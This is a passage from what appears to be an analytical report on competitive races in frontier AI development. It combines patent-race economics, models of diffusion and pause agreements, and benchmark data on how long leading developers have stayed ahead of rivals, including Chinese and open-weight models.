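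Gradual harm also weakens two of the reasons for restraint in these models. Fudenberg and Koh's firms slow down because a disaster would end their profits, but companies might keep earning more each year as people gradually lost control of their institutions. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are evidence that a technology is safe. If harm built up unnoticed, such years would encourage people to adopt the technology more widely, and by the time they saw the damage, they might be unable to switch back.

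## Catch-up, leapfrogging and diffusion in theory

A developer that waits until its system is safer gives its rivals time to catch up. Economists studied this problem in patent races, in which firms compete to make the same invention first. By the late 1980s, they had shown that small changes in the assumptions about catching up can determine whether firms race at all.

### How a small lead can end a race

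*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms whose chance of success in any month rises with the time they have already spent on research. Research therefore loses money at first and becomes profitable later. The patent is valuable enough that a firm researching alone would expect a profit, but if both firms continued until one succeeded, each would expect a loss.

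In that case, a head start of any length decides the race. A firm will bear the early losses only if it expects to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. The firm that started first reaches that point first and will not quit after that. The follower would still expect a loss at that moment and have to give up, so it does better never to start. This holds even if the follower could get lucky and its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

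This result may not hold if the follower can leapfrog the leader, meaning pass it and become the favourite. In a two-stage race, for example, a follower that happens to finish the first stage before the leader may then drive the leader out.

Slow information also makes leapfrogging possible. In another of the 1983 models, each firm can rest or take one or two steps in each period, and it learns what its rival did only after the period ends. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins.

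Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. Two firms that are each one step from the finish both take two steps, and each expects 50 − 20 = 30. If the follower needs two steps and the leader only one, the leader would like to save money by taking one step, but the follower could then force a tie by taking two. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time and the follower gives up 76 percent of the time. The leader expects 80 and the follower expects nothing.

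A follower two steps behind always gives up, and the leader then finishes at the cheaper, slower pace. If firms learn about each other twice as often, the largest gap at which a follower stays in the race halves. As the information lag approaches zero, any lead ends the race.

If AI development worked like this, a clear lead and good monitoring would give the leader plenty of time for precautions. But the model's firms quit because they earn nothing unless they win, whereas an AI company in second place can sell its products while it tries to catch up. A follower may also keep competing because a risky move might bring it level, as happens in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) when the follower is not far behind. If the risky move becomes predictable, a small lead again ends the race. Skipping safety tests could be such a move for an AI developer, much like the gambles of the weaker state in Stafford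 and colleagues' model.

### Effort and the size of the gap

Other patent-race models describe how hard firms work at each point in the race. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behavior in the first stage at most. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) makes progress uncertain. The leader then works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In the two-stage race of Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), both firms also work harder if the follower catches up.

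Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, study a race that never ends. Two firms in each industry compete on price, and each innovation lowers a firm's costs. A follower must catch up before it can take the lead. When innovations are very large, firms work hardest when they are level, because an innovation lets them escape price competition with an equal. When innovations are very small, a follower's effort can grow with the gap, since one success is enough to close it entirely.

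The model also shows what imitation does to the pace of progress. A follower can draw level through its own research or, at a rate h, through imitation. If level firms each put in an effort x₀ and a follower puts in x₁, the firms are level for a share

(x₁ + h) / (2x₀ + x₁ + h)

of the time when innovations are very large. Only level firms then advance the frontier, since a leader already earns nearly as much as it can. The figures below use the model's equations with a discount rate of 5 percent, a profit of 1 for a leader and 0 for any other firm, and a research cost of x² for an effort of x.

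| Ease of imitation (h) | Effort of each firm when level | Share of time level | Frontier advances per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 17% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 57% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.19 |

Imitation makes innovation less profitable, so firms that are level try less hard, but it also makes firms level more often. Some imitation therefore speeds up progress, while a lot slows it down. Aghion and colleagues welcome the faster growth, but someone worried about AI races might conclude that a moderate amount of copying could be worse than none or a great deal.

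None of these models includes the shared disaster that Fudenberg and Koh later added. "Effort" in a patent race means money spent on research, which doesn't directly measure precautions. The results apply to safety only if developers that spend more on research also take fewer precautions. Under that assumption, the 1987 findings agree with Roussel and colleagues' result that developers are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly equal.

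### A follower that learns from the leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives the follower two sources of progress. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B).

The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. The second is diffusion, in which followers gain the leader's knowledge through channels such as publications, open releases, staff moves and imitation. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap, 10.6 percent in the main calibration, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and stops when the two are level.

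A lead can be measured as a capability gap (here F − F_B), a calendar lag, or a catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped.

In Gan's model, the follower has a calendar lag of six months but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, and by these equations it closes half the gap in less than five months. The rest takes another seven months because the follower has less and less left to learn from the leader. By the eleventh month, about 90 percent of its progress comes from its own research, which is slow.

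For a follower whose own research advances at a constant rate a, the catch-up time from a gap G is

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

If such a follower was keeping pace with the leader and got 80 percent of its progress from diffusion, its catch-up time is twice its calendar lag. With no diffusion, the two are equal.

Gan's 12-month catch-up time is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, which suggested that a lead of four to eight months would take about 12 months to close. Gan sets the strength of diffusion to match. If speeds are constant, diffusion would then supply 94 percent of the follower's progress for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. Nobody has measured this share directly.

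A follower that is also six months behind, but has the leader's computing power and no diffusion, reaches the leader's current level in 4.4 months. It is faster because it retraces the leader's last six months of work with the larger stock of chips available now. With half the leader's computing power, which is what the leader had six months ago, it would need exactly six months. Gan's main follower, by contrast, does its own research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow.

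### How much safety a lead can buy

A leader that wants to stop and work on safety needs to know how long a follower would take to catch up. A leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months against Gan's main follower, but for only 4.4 months against a follower with equal computing power.

Suppose the leader stops at the start of the takeoff period and moves all its research compute into safety. By Gan's equations, 12 months of this reduces the hazard at any given capability to about 11 percent of what it was, while 4.4 months reduces it to about 44 percent. The same calendar lag can therefore allow very different reductions in hazard.

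If both sides race, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers this to 29 percent if the leader works on safety, but only to 71 percent if it uses the chips to serve customers. In a takeoff twice as long, the best pause by the leader still leaves a 49 percent chance.

These figures assume that the first developer to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defence. If the follower's system stays dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. A lead gives the leader time to make its own system safe but does little to prevent a disaster caused by the follower.

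### Slowing down alone

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead for good. With constant speeds, let ν be the leader's pace. The gap then moves towards

(ν − a)/δ.

If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, this value is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. Diffusion cannot carry a follower past the leader, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first.

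In the main calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader can match that pace by putting about 0.86 percent of its compute into research, instead of the usual 50 percent. The common rule that served domestic labs best in Gan's other model allowed only 0.06 percent for research, and under that rule a foreign follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

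Staying just ahead is also dangerous. At the lowest research share that keeps the lead, the takeoff period lasts almost four years, the follower has nearly caught up by the end, and the chance of catastrophe is 72 percent. The best constant research share when the follower is racing is 2.5 percent, which gives a 57 percent chance of catastrophe, with more than half of that risk coming from the follower. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent and using 5 percent for research lowers the chance to 41 percent.

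### The clock on a joint pause

If both countries pause, the follower no longer gains on the leader, so the pause can last longer. In Gan's calibration, a 24-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent. But each country could resume work in secret, and the other would have to find out and restart in time.

The time available for this response shrinks even though the capability gap stays the same. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. Gan asks when this makes an agreement impossible to sustain.

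In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Complying is the better choice if the chance of discovery is at least 32 percent. The shorter the catch-up time, the more intensive monitoring must be to reach that chance. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because the agreement gains it only that much.

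| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could sustain the agreement until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, they could not start the agreement at all. If restarting took two months, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.

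An agreement is harder between more similar rivals. A follower that is six months behind with equal computing power starts with a catch-up time of 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would also help by making compliance more valuable. In the main example, this requirement extends cooperation to month 25.5.

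Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast for a real treaty. The 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68 percent of the time.

The example also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The follower's secret progress is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

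### The wait that Amodei proposed

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a much shorter delay. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a government agency could extend the wait.

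A wait of two or three months is shorter than both catch-up times at the start of Gan's example, 12 months and 4.4 months. It is also milder than a halt, since developers could continue research with older models. But the wait would apply again to each new model. Gan's equations imply that if research always used models two to three months old, an 18-month takeoff would take about two and a half to three and a half months longer.

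A company that adopted the wait alone could be overtaken. Freedom Bunker also reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that their models are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A law that imposed the wait on every US developer would leave their order unchanged and use up only part of their lead over China.

Even so, a delay that applies only to the leading country might increase the danger. Gan tests a rule under which the leader's research must use models from a fixed number of months earlier. Without a foreign rival, the rule lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent. With a follower racing at full speed, however, it raises the chance that either country causes one from 80 to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when AI does much of the research.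 The follower then nearly catches up, so two very dangerous systems exist at once. This result depends on the assumption that the follower takes fewer precautions and ignores the rule.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this plainly inadequate. If there were six more generations of models, which he thinks optimistic, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

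Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China. He thinks a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement. In Gan's models, even the 12-month catch-up time lets the leader stop for only a year, which supports his point about the lead. But the models also show that an agreement lasting many years would need cheap monitoring or some other way to offset the growth of computing power.

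### Publishing every finding

Diffusion shortens the time a leader can spend on safety, but it also makes getting ahead less rewarding. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers the extreme case where every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. All labs then work from the same frontier and finish together, so none can improve its odds of winning the prize by working faster.

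Publication also changes how a lab weighs the danger it creates. With three labs and private findings, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but adds to the hazard at only one of three frontiers. With shared findings, its extra research moves each of the three labs forward a third as far, so the lab's benefit and the added hazard are in the same proportion as for the whole industry. Labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent.

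Gan calls this case ideal and gives three reasons why real releases fall short of it. First, a lab that publishes three months late can keep a head start of up to three months, which improves its odds against a rival by about 25 percent at the model's contest sensitivity. Second, labs can keep some of their research private, and would then compete on that. Third, foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish.

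That last objection is serious because it turns the advantage of publication into a disadvantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving diffusion to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. Together, the two papers support free exchange among domestic labs and secrecy towards foreign ones. A finding that several large companies share would be hard to keep inside one country, and even harder if they published it.

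Amodei wants less diffusion to China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on chip exports, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures would reduce both terms in Gan's follower equation.

Publication can also give dangerous capabilities to people outside the race. In Gan's models, only the developers' own systems can cause a catastrophe. A released AI model that helps its users build weapons would add a hazard that grows with the number of users, and slowing the race would not remove that hazard.

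Publishing safety findings has a better trade-off, because it can make the follower's system safer without helping it catch up. When the follower's system stays dangerous until it finishes, the leader's longest pause left a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 47 percent if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Some discoveries, such as a better way to make a model follow instructions, would improve both safety and capability, so developers would have to decide whether to publish them.

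## How long leads have lasted among frontier developers

Gan's catch-up time is an assumption, but public test scores show how long each model has stayed in first place and how many months other developers took to match it.

### Models and developers in first place

The longest record of these leads comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks. In a comparison published in July 2026, Epoch AI took every model that had beaten all earlier ones on release and counted the days until the next such model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, 17 models led, for a median of about seven weeks.

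The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as a lead that changed hands 17 times, but a developer that replaces its own best model keeps the lead. The table below therefore measures how long each developer stayed in front by adding up the time its consecutive models held the record. It uses Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, with scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Leading developer | From | Until | Days | Record-setting models |
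|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
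| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still leading on 1 September | 84 so far | Claude Fable 5 |

For example, o1-mini led for 96 days and o1 for 104, so OpenAI led for 200. (The July comparison gives o1 only 98 days because it dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier.)

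First place passed from one developer to another only nine times. In the other eight changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The median completed turn after GPT-4's is 78 days, or about 11 weeks, but this is not typical of either OpenAI or its rivals. OpenAI's four turns in that period averaged 167 days, while its rivals' four completed turns averaged 41. In total, OpenAI led for 1,020 of the 1,267 days, or about 80 percent of the time. A modeller who used the seven-week figure for developers would understate OpenAI's average turn in first place by a factor of more than three.

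### Narrow margins

Some of these lead changes may not have been real. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90 percent interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September data, but in the July version it was 0.3 points behind and OpenAI still led. Scores move because Epoch AI fits the index to all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift the scores of old models.

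If a developer must win by at least one point to take the lead, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 no longer count as taking it. The lead then changes developers six times, and OpenAI's share of the time in the lead rises to 90 percent. OpenAI's first lead lasts 464 days instead of 352, and its latest, which began in December 2025, had not ended by 1 September.

The leader can also depend on the index. When Artificial Analysis updated its index in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. The index also ranked Claude Opus 5 above Claude Fable 5, while Epoch AI's data rank them in the opposite order. Epoch's data include neither of the tied models, so Anthropic's latest lead there may have ended since.

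### How long rivals take to match a record

For race models, the time other developers took to reach a record score is more useful than the time a developer held first place, because a developer can stay first for half a year with a rival just behind it throughout. The next table gives these catch-up times in months for five OpenAI records, again calculated from the September scores. A rival counts as having caught up once it is within one point of the record.

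| Record | Anthropic | Google | Best Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| o1, December 2024 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 1.5 | not by 1 September | not by 1 September |

Since o1, Anthropic has matched each of these records in less than four months, and until this year Google was about as fast. xAI and Meta took six to eight months to match GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, about as long as the best Chinese developer took. These figures fit Amodei's estimates of the gap between US developers and the gap between the US and China.

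Allowing a one-point shortfall makes some lags much shorter. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within half a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after 2.3 months, but Google did not match that score until August 2026, after eight months. Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the same score by a tenth of a point, so Anthropic's lag is 1.8 months with the allowance and 4.1 months without it. Differences this small mean little in practice, so the shorter times are probably the better guide, but anyone quoting a lag in months should say what counted as catching up.

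### Open-weight and Chinese models

Several organisations track how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, lag behind the frontier. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so the lag shows how soon a capability passes out of the control of the developer that first reached it.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on the index, it measured the time between the first model of any kind to reach that score and the first open-weight model to do so. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with the best closed model until o1-mini came out.

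In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by four months so far that year. This time, it took the best open-weight model available each day and identified the last date when the record-holder was not significantly better. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the period and method both changed and four months is within the earlier estimate's interval.

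The May estimate also uses a lenient test for catching up. It counts an open-weight model as level if the model won in at least 5 percent of the simulated re-runs of the index. If the model needed a higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the index's recent pace.

In Epoch AI's data from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI compared the best Chinese model on each day with the US record and treated scores within one point as equal. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4. Every model that set an overall record in those years came from the United States.

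A lag measured daily grows until the follower releases something new, then drops suddenly. Applying the same rule to the September 2026 scores gives a Chinese lag of about seven months on 15 July. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to a little over four months. By 1 September it was back to nearly six, although Chinese developers' capabilities had not declined. A lag quoted for a single date can therefore differ from the usual lag by a couple of months in either direction.

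### Lags in particular skills

An index of general capability may not track the skills that matter most for safety. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the strongest models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The upper figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet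 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

In tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by six to ten months. The shorter lag since then may not last. AISI found some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on a cyber version of the index. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their figures do not establish that the lag grew between July and October.

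A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. If closed models have just improved sharply, a model that only matches those of four months ago is far less capable than the current ones.

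The same is true outside security. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and that open-weight models were about seven months behind. At that average rate, seven months corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates for open-weight and Chinese models differ less than they appear to. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two groups largely overlap. The open-weight group also includes Llama 3.1-405B, which closed the gap in 2024 but does not count toward the Chinese average. The rest of the difference comes from the periods covered, the rule for ties, and whether the estimates average days or scores.

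A more serious problem is that developers can train for the tests. When a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can tune its model to them or let them into the training data, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see, than on public ones, plausibly because open-weight developers optimise harder for the public ones. The index relies on many public benchmarks, so the lag of four months is more likely too short than too long.

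However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A developer with a particular use in mind would probably make that effort.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Every figure so far measures leads from the day of release. A developer's real lead begins earlier, when its own researchers can use a working model. The date a company finished training is usually not public, so only a few cases give any idea of the delay before release.

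Epoch AI's data give 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date, 117 days later. In between, Google held first place for 16 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the December version of o3 was about as capable as the one Epoch AI scored, OpenAI already had a better model throughout those 16 days. Counting o3 from December removes Google's lead from the table of developers and merges two of OpenAI's leads into one of 432 days. OpenAI must have had o3 before announcing it, so 117 days is a minimum for the delay between having the model and releasing it.

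A lead may also begin before a model's public release. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had not released the model publicly, but selected partners were already using it to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The model is not among the record-setting models in the September data, which show Anthropic in the lead only from June, so Anthropic may have been ahead for some weeks or months before that.

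The gap between companies' internal and public models may be larger now. Axios reported in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, but it did not quantify the difference. If research inside a company speeds up, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap grows even if the release delay stays the same. At the index's recent pace, a four-month delay produces a gap of about 5 points, and at twice that pace, the gap is more than 9 points.

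Unreleased AI systems can cause two kinds of error in a race model, and public data cannot show which has occurred. The leader may be further ahead than public scores show, which would give it more time for precautions. Or several developers may have equally strong unreleased systems, so that the race is as close as it looks but every developer is nearer to the finish than the scores show.

The length of a lead also depends on when developers choose to release. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the July version of the scores, both beat the previous record, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 0.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. If OpenAI had waited a week, Anthropic would have held first place for that week, even though neither company's technology would have been different.

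### What followers owe to the leader

To convert a calendar lag into a catch-up time, a modeller must know how much the follower learns from the leader. The most disputed way of learning is distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Neither side gave a figure for distillation's share of the narrowing that could be used in an equation like Gan's. Both have an interest in the answer, because it affects how much credit Chinese developers deserve and how much good tighter controls would do.

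The timing of a match is only weak evidence of whether a developer distilled the leading model or worked independently. A developer using distillation would have to wait for access to the new model, collect its outputs, train on them and test the result. A lag of several months would allow time for either distillation or independent work. Anthropic matched GPT-5.5 Pro in under seven weeks, which suggests that it did most of the work while OpenAI was still developing its model.

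Open release spreads capabilities further than distillation does, because it reaches people who could never train a frontier model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. By then the original leader usually has more capable models, but anyone can run a model with the old capability at home without supervision.

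### Whether a technical lead brings a commercial one

The consumer-hardware result led Epoch AI to expect that a company will find it hard to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of performance if others can soon match it. The company would have to keep improving its models or compete on something else, such as how well they work with other software. Winner-take-all models instead assume that being first in capability leads to a lasting reward.

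Prices show a similar pattern. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, released in June. Within about four months, a customer who needed only that level of performance could buy it for 60 percent less. The comparison uses the developers' advertised prices and excludes tasks that the weaker model could not do reliably.

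Users have been more loyal than those prices suggest. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in all. This growth continued even though Google and Anthropic each took first place from OpenAI at least twice during those years.

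But Google also grew quickly while spending hardly any time in the lead. The Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to over 1 billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Between the start of that year and September, Google held first place on Epoch AI's index for only 23 days. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine, phones and email, and this may matter more to them than a few points on an index.

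So a company can keep a large share of users after losing the technical lead, and can win users without having it. This is evidence against the strongest version of winner-take-all, at least for consumer products so far. It does not show how much GPT-4's year-long lead was worth to OpenAI, which might have far fewer users today if a rival had matched GPT-4 in 2023. User numbers are also a poor measure of profit, because many users pay nothing. OpenAI's weekly count is not comparable with Google's monthly one.

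The commercial record comes entirely from systems that gave no developer a decisive advantage in research or military power, so it doesn't settle what would happen if one developer reached AI that could automate its own research. Customers can switch to a rival's chatbot within minutes, but a rival may be unable to catch up with a developer that has a decisive advantage.

### What a modeller still has to assume

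The order and dates of public releases are known almost exactly. The lags between them are known to within a few months, and the uncertainty depends mostly on what counts as a tie. A modeller can assume, with some confidence, a lag of two to four months between the top US developers and six to eight months for the best Chinese and open-weight models. The second range gives more weight to results from stricter tie rules and specialised tests, to allow for training on public benchmarks.

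Catch-up time is much less certain, since no leader has stopped development. The closest thing to an experiment followed the release of GPT-4, when OpenAI released nothing that scored higher until April 2024. The fastest rival took almost a year to match GPT-4. That is about as long as the 12 months in Gan's example, but the agreement may be a coincidence. OpenAI kept working in private, and today's rivals differ from those of 2023.

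If followers learn from the leader, the matching times since then likely underestimate catch-up time. A modeller has to assume how strong this diffusion is, and Gan's calibration showed that the choice can double the time a leader has for safety work.

The size of any hidden lead and contest sensitivity are also matters of judgement. Measuring contest sensitivity would require knowing how often developers with a given head start went on to win a lasting prize. The leading developer on Epoch AI's index has changed nine times, though some of those changes were within the margin of error, and nobody has yet won the kind of prize the models describe.

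## What the models conclude when observed leads are put in

The calculations below put the measured lags into the models to see which conclusions change, which is possible even without a final winner to observe. They are illustrations, not published estimates, and the models' authors did not make them.

### A seven-week lead in the one-shot race

In the one-shot race with public capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader's safety equals its margin divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Lags in months can supply both numbers. If a developer saves M months by dropping all precautions, a lead of L months is a margin of L/M.

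Enmity depends on how much a developer loses by coming second. If the winner shuts the loser out for good, enmity is 1. If the loser instead misses L months of profit and then earns as much as the winner, enmity is 1 − e^(−rL), the share of the value of winning that it loses at a discount rate r.

According to The Decoder, a typical record-setting model has stayed on top for seven weeks, so L is set here at 1.6 months. The top US developers have mostly taken a little longer to match one another. With M at 6 months and r at 1 percent a month, the margin is 1.6/6, or 0.27. If the prize is permanent, the leader chooses a safety of 0.27 and faces a 73 percent chance of disaster. If the prize is temporary, enmity is only 0.016 and the leader takes full precautions.

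The difference comes from the rival's choice. To overtake a fully careful leader, the rival must cut its own safety below 0.73, accepting at least a 27 percent chance of disaster. That risk can be worth taking to avoid losing everything, but not to avoid losing 1.6 percent. If the two developers split the market once the rival has caught up, finishing second means losing about 3 percent of the winner's total, and the leader can still be fully careful.

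When the prize is temporary, the length of the lead has almost no effect on the result. Halving the lead halves the leader's room for precautions, but it also roughly halves what the rival would gain by overtaking. The leader can take full precautions at any L as long as rM is at most 1. If r is 1 percent a month, precautions could take up to 100 months, or 50 if the rival needs twice its calendar lag to catch up. When the prize is permanent, halving the lead halves safety, because the rival has as much to lose as before. A short lead is therefore not enough to predict a race to the bottom.

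Developers that are exactly level have no lead to give up for precautions. In the version of the race by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which luck also matters, two level developers take full precautions if winning brings only a seven-week advantage. They would take fewer only if the race were so decisive that a two-day head start won it about 78 percent of the time.

### How much of the prize has to last

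A real prize is probably part permanent and part temporary. If a share q is permanent and the rest lasts only until the rival catches up, enmity is

q + (1 − q)(1 − e^(−rL)).

In the main example, the leader takes full precautions as long as q, the permanent share of the prize, is no more than about one quarter. If half of the prize is permanent, the leader's safety falls to 0.53. The last column below gives the largest permanent share at which the leader still takes full precautions.

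| Lead (L, months) | Cost of precautions (M, months) | Discount rate (r, per month) | Safety, permanent prize | Safety, temporary prize | Largest permanent share with full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6 | 1% | 0.27 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 1% | 0.50 | 1 | 48% |
| 7 | 6 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.6 | 6 | 5% | 0.27 | 1 | 21% |
| 7 | 24 | 1% | 0.29 | 1 | 24% |
| 1.6 | 24 | 1% | 0.07 | 1 | 5% |
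| 1.6 | 24 | 5% | 0.07 | 0.87 | none |
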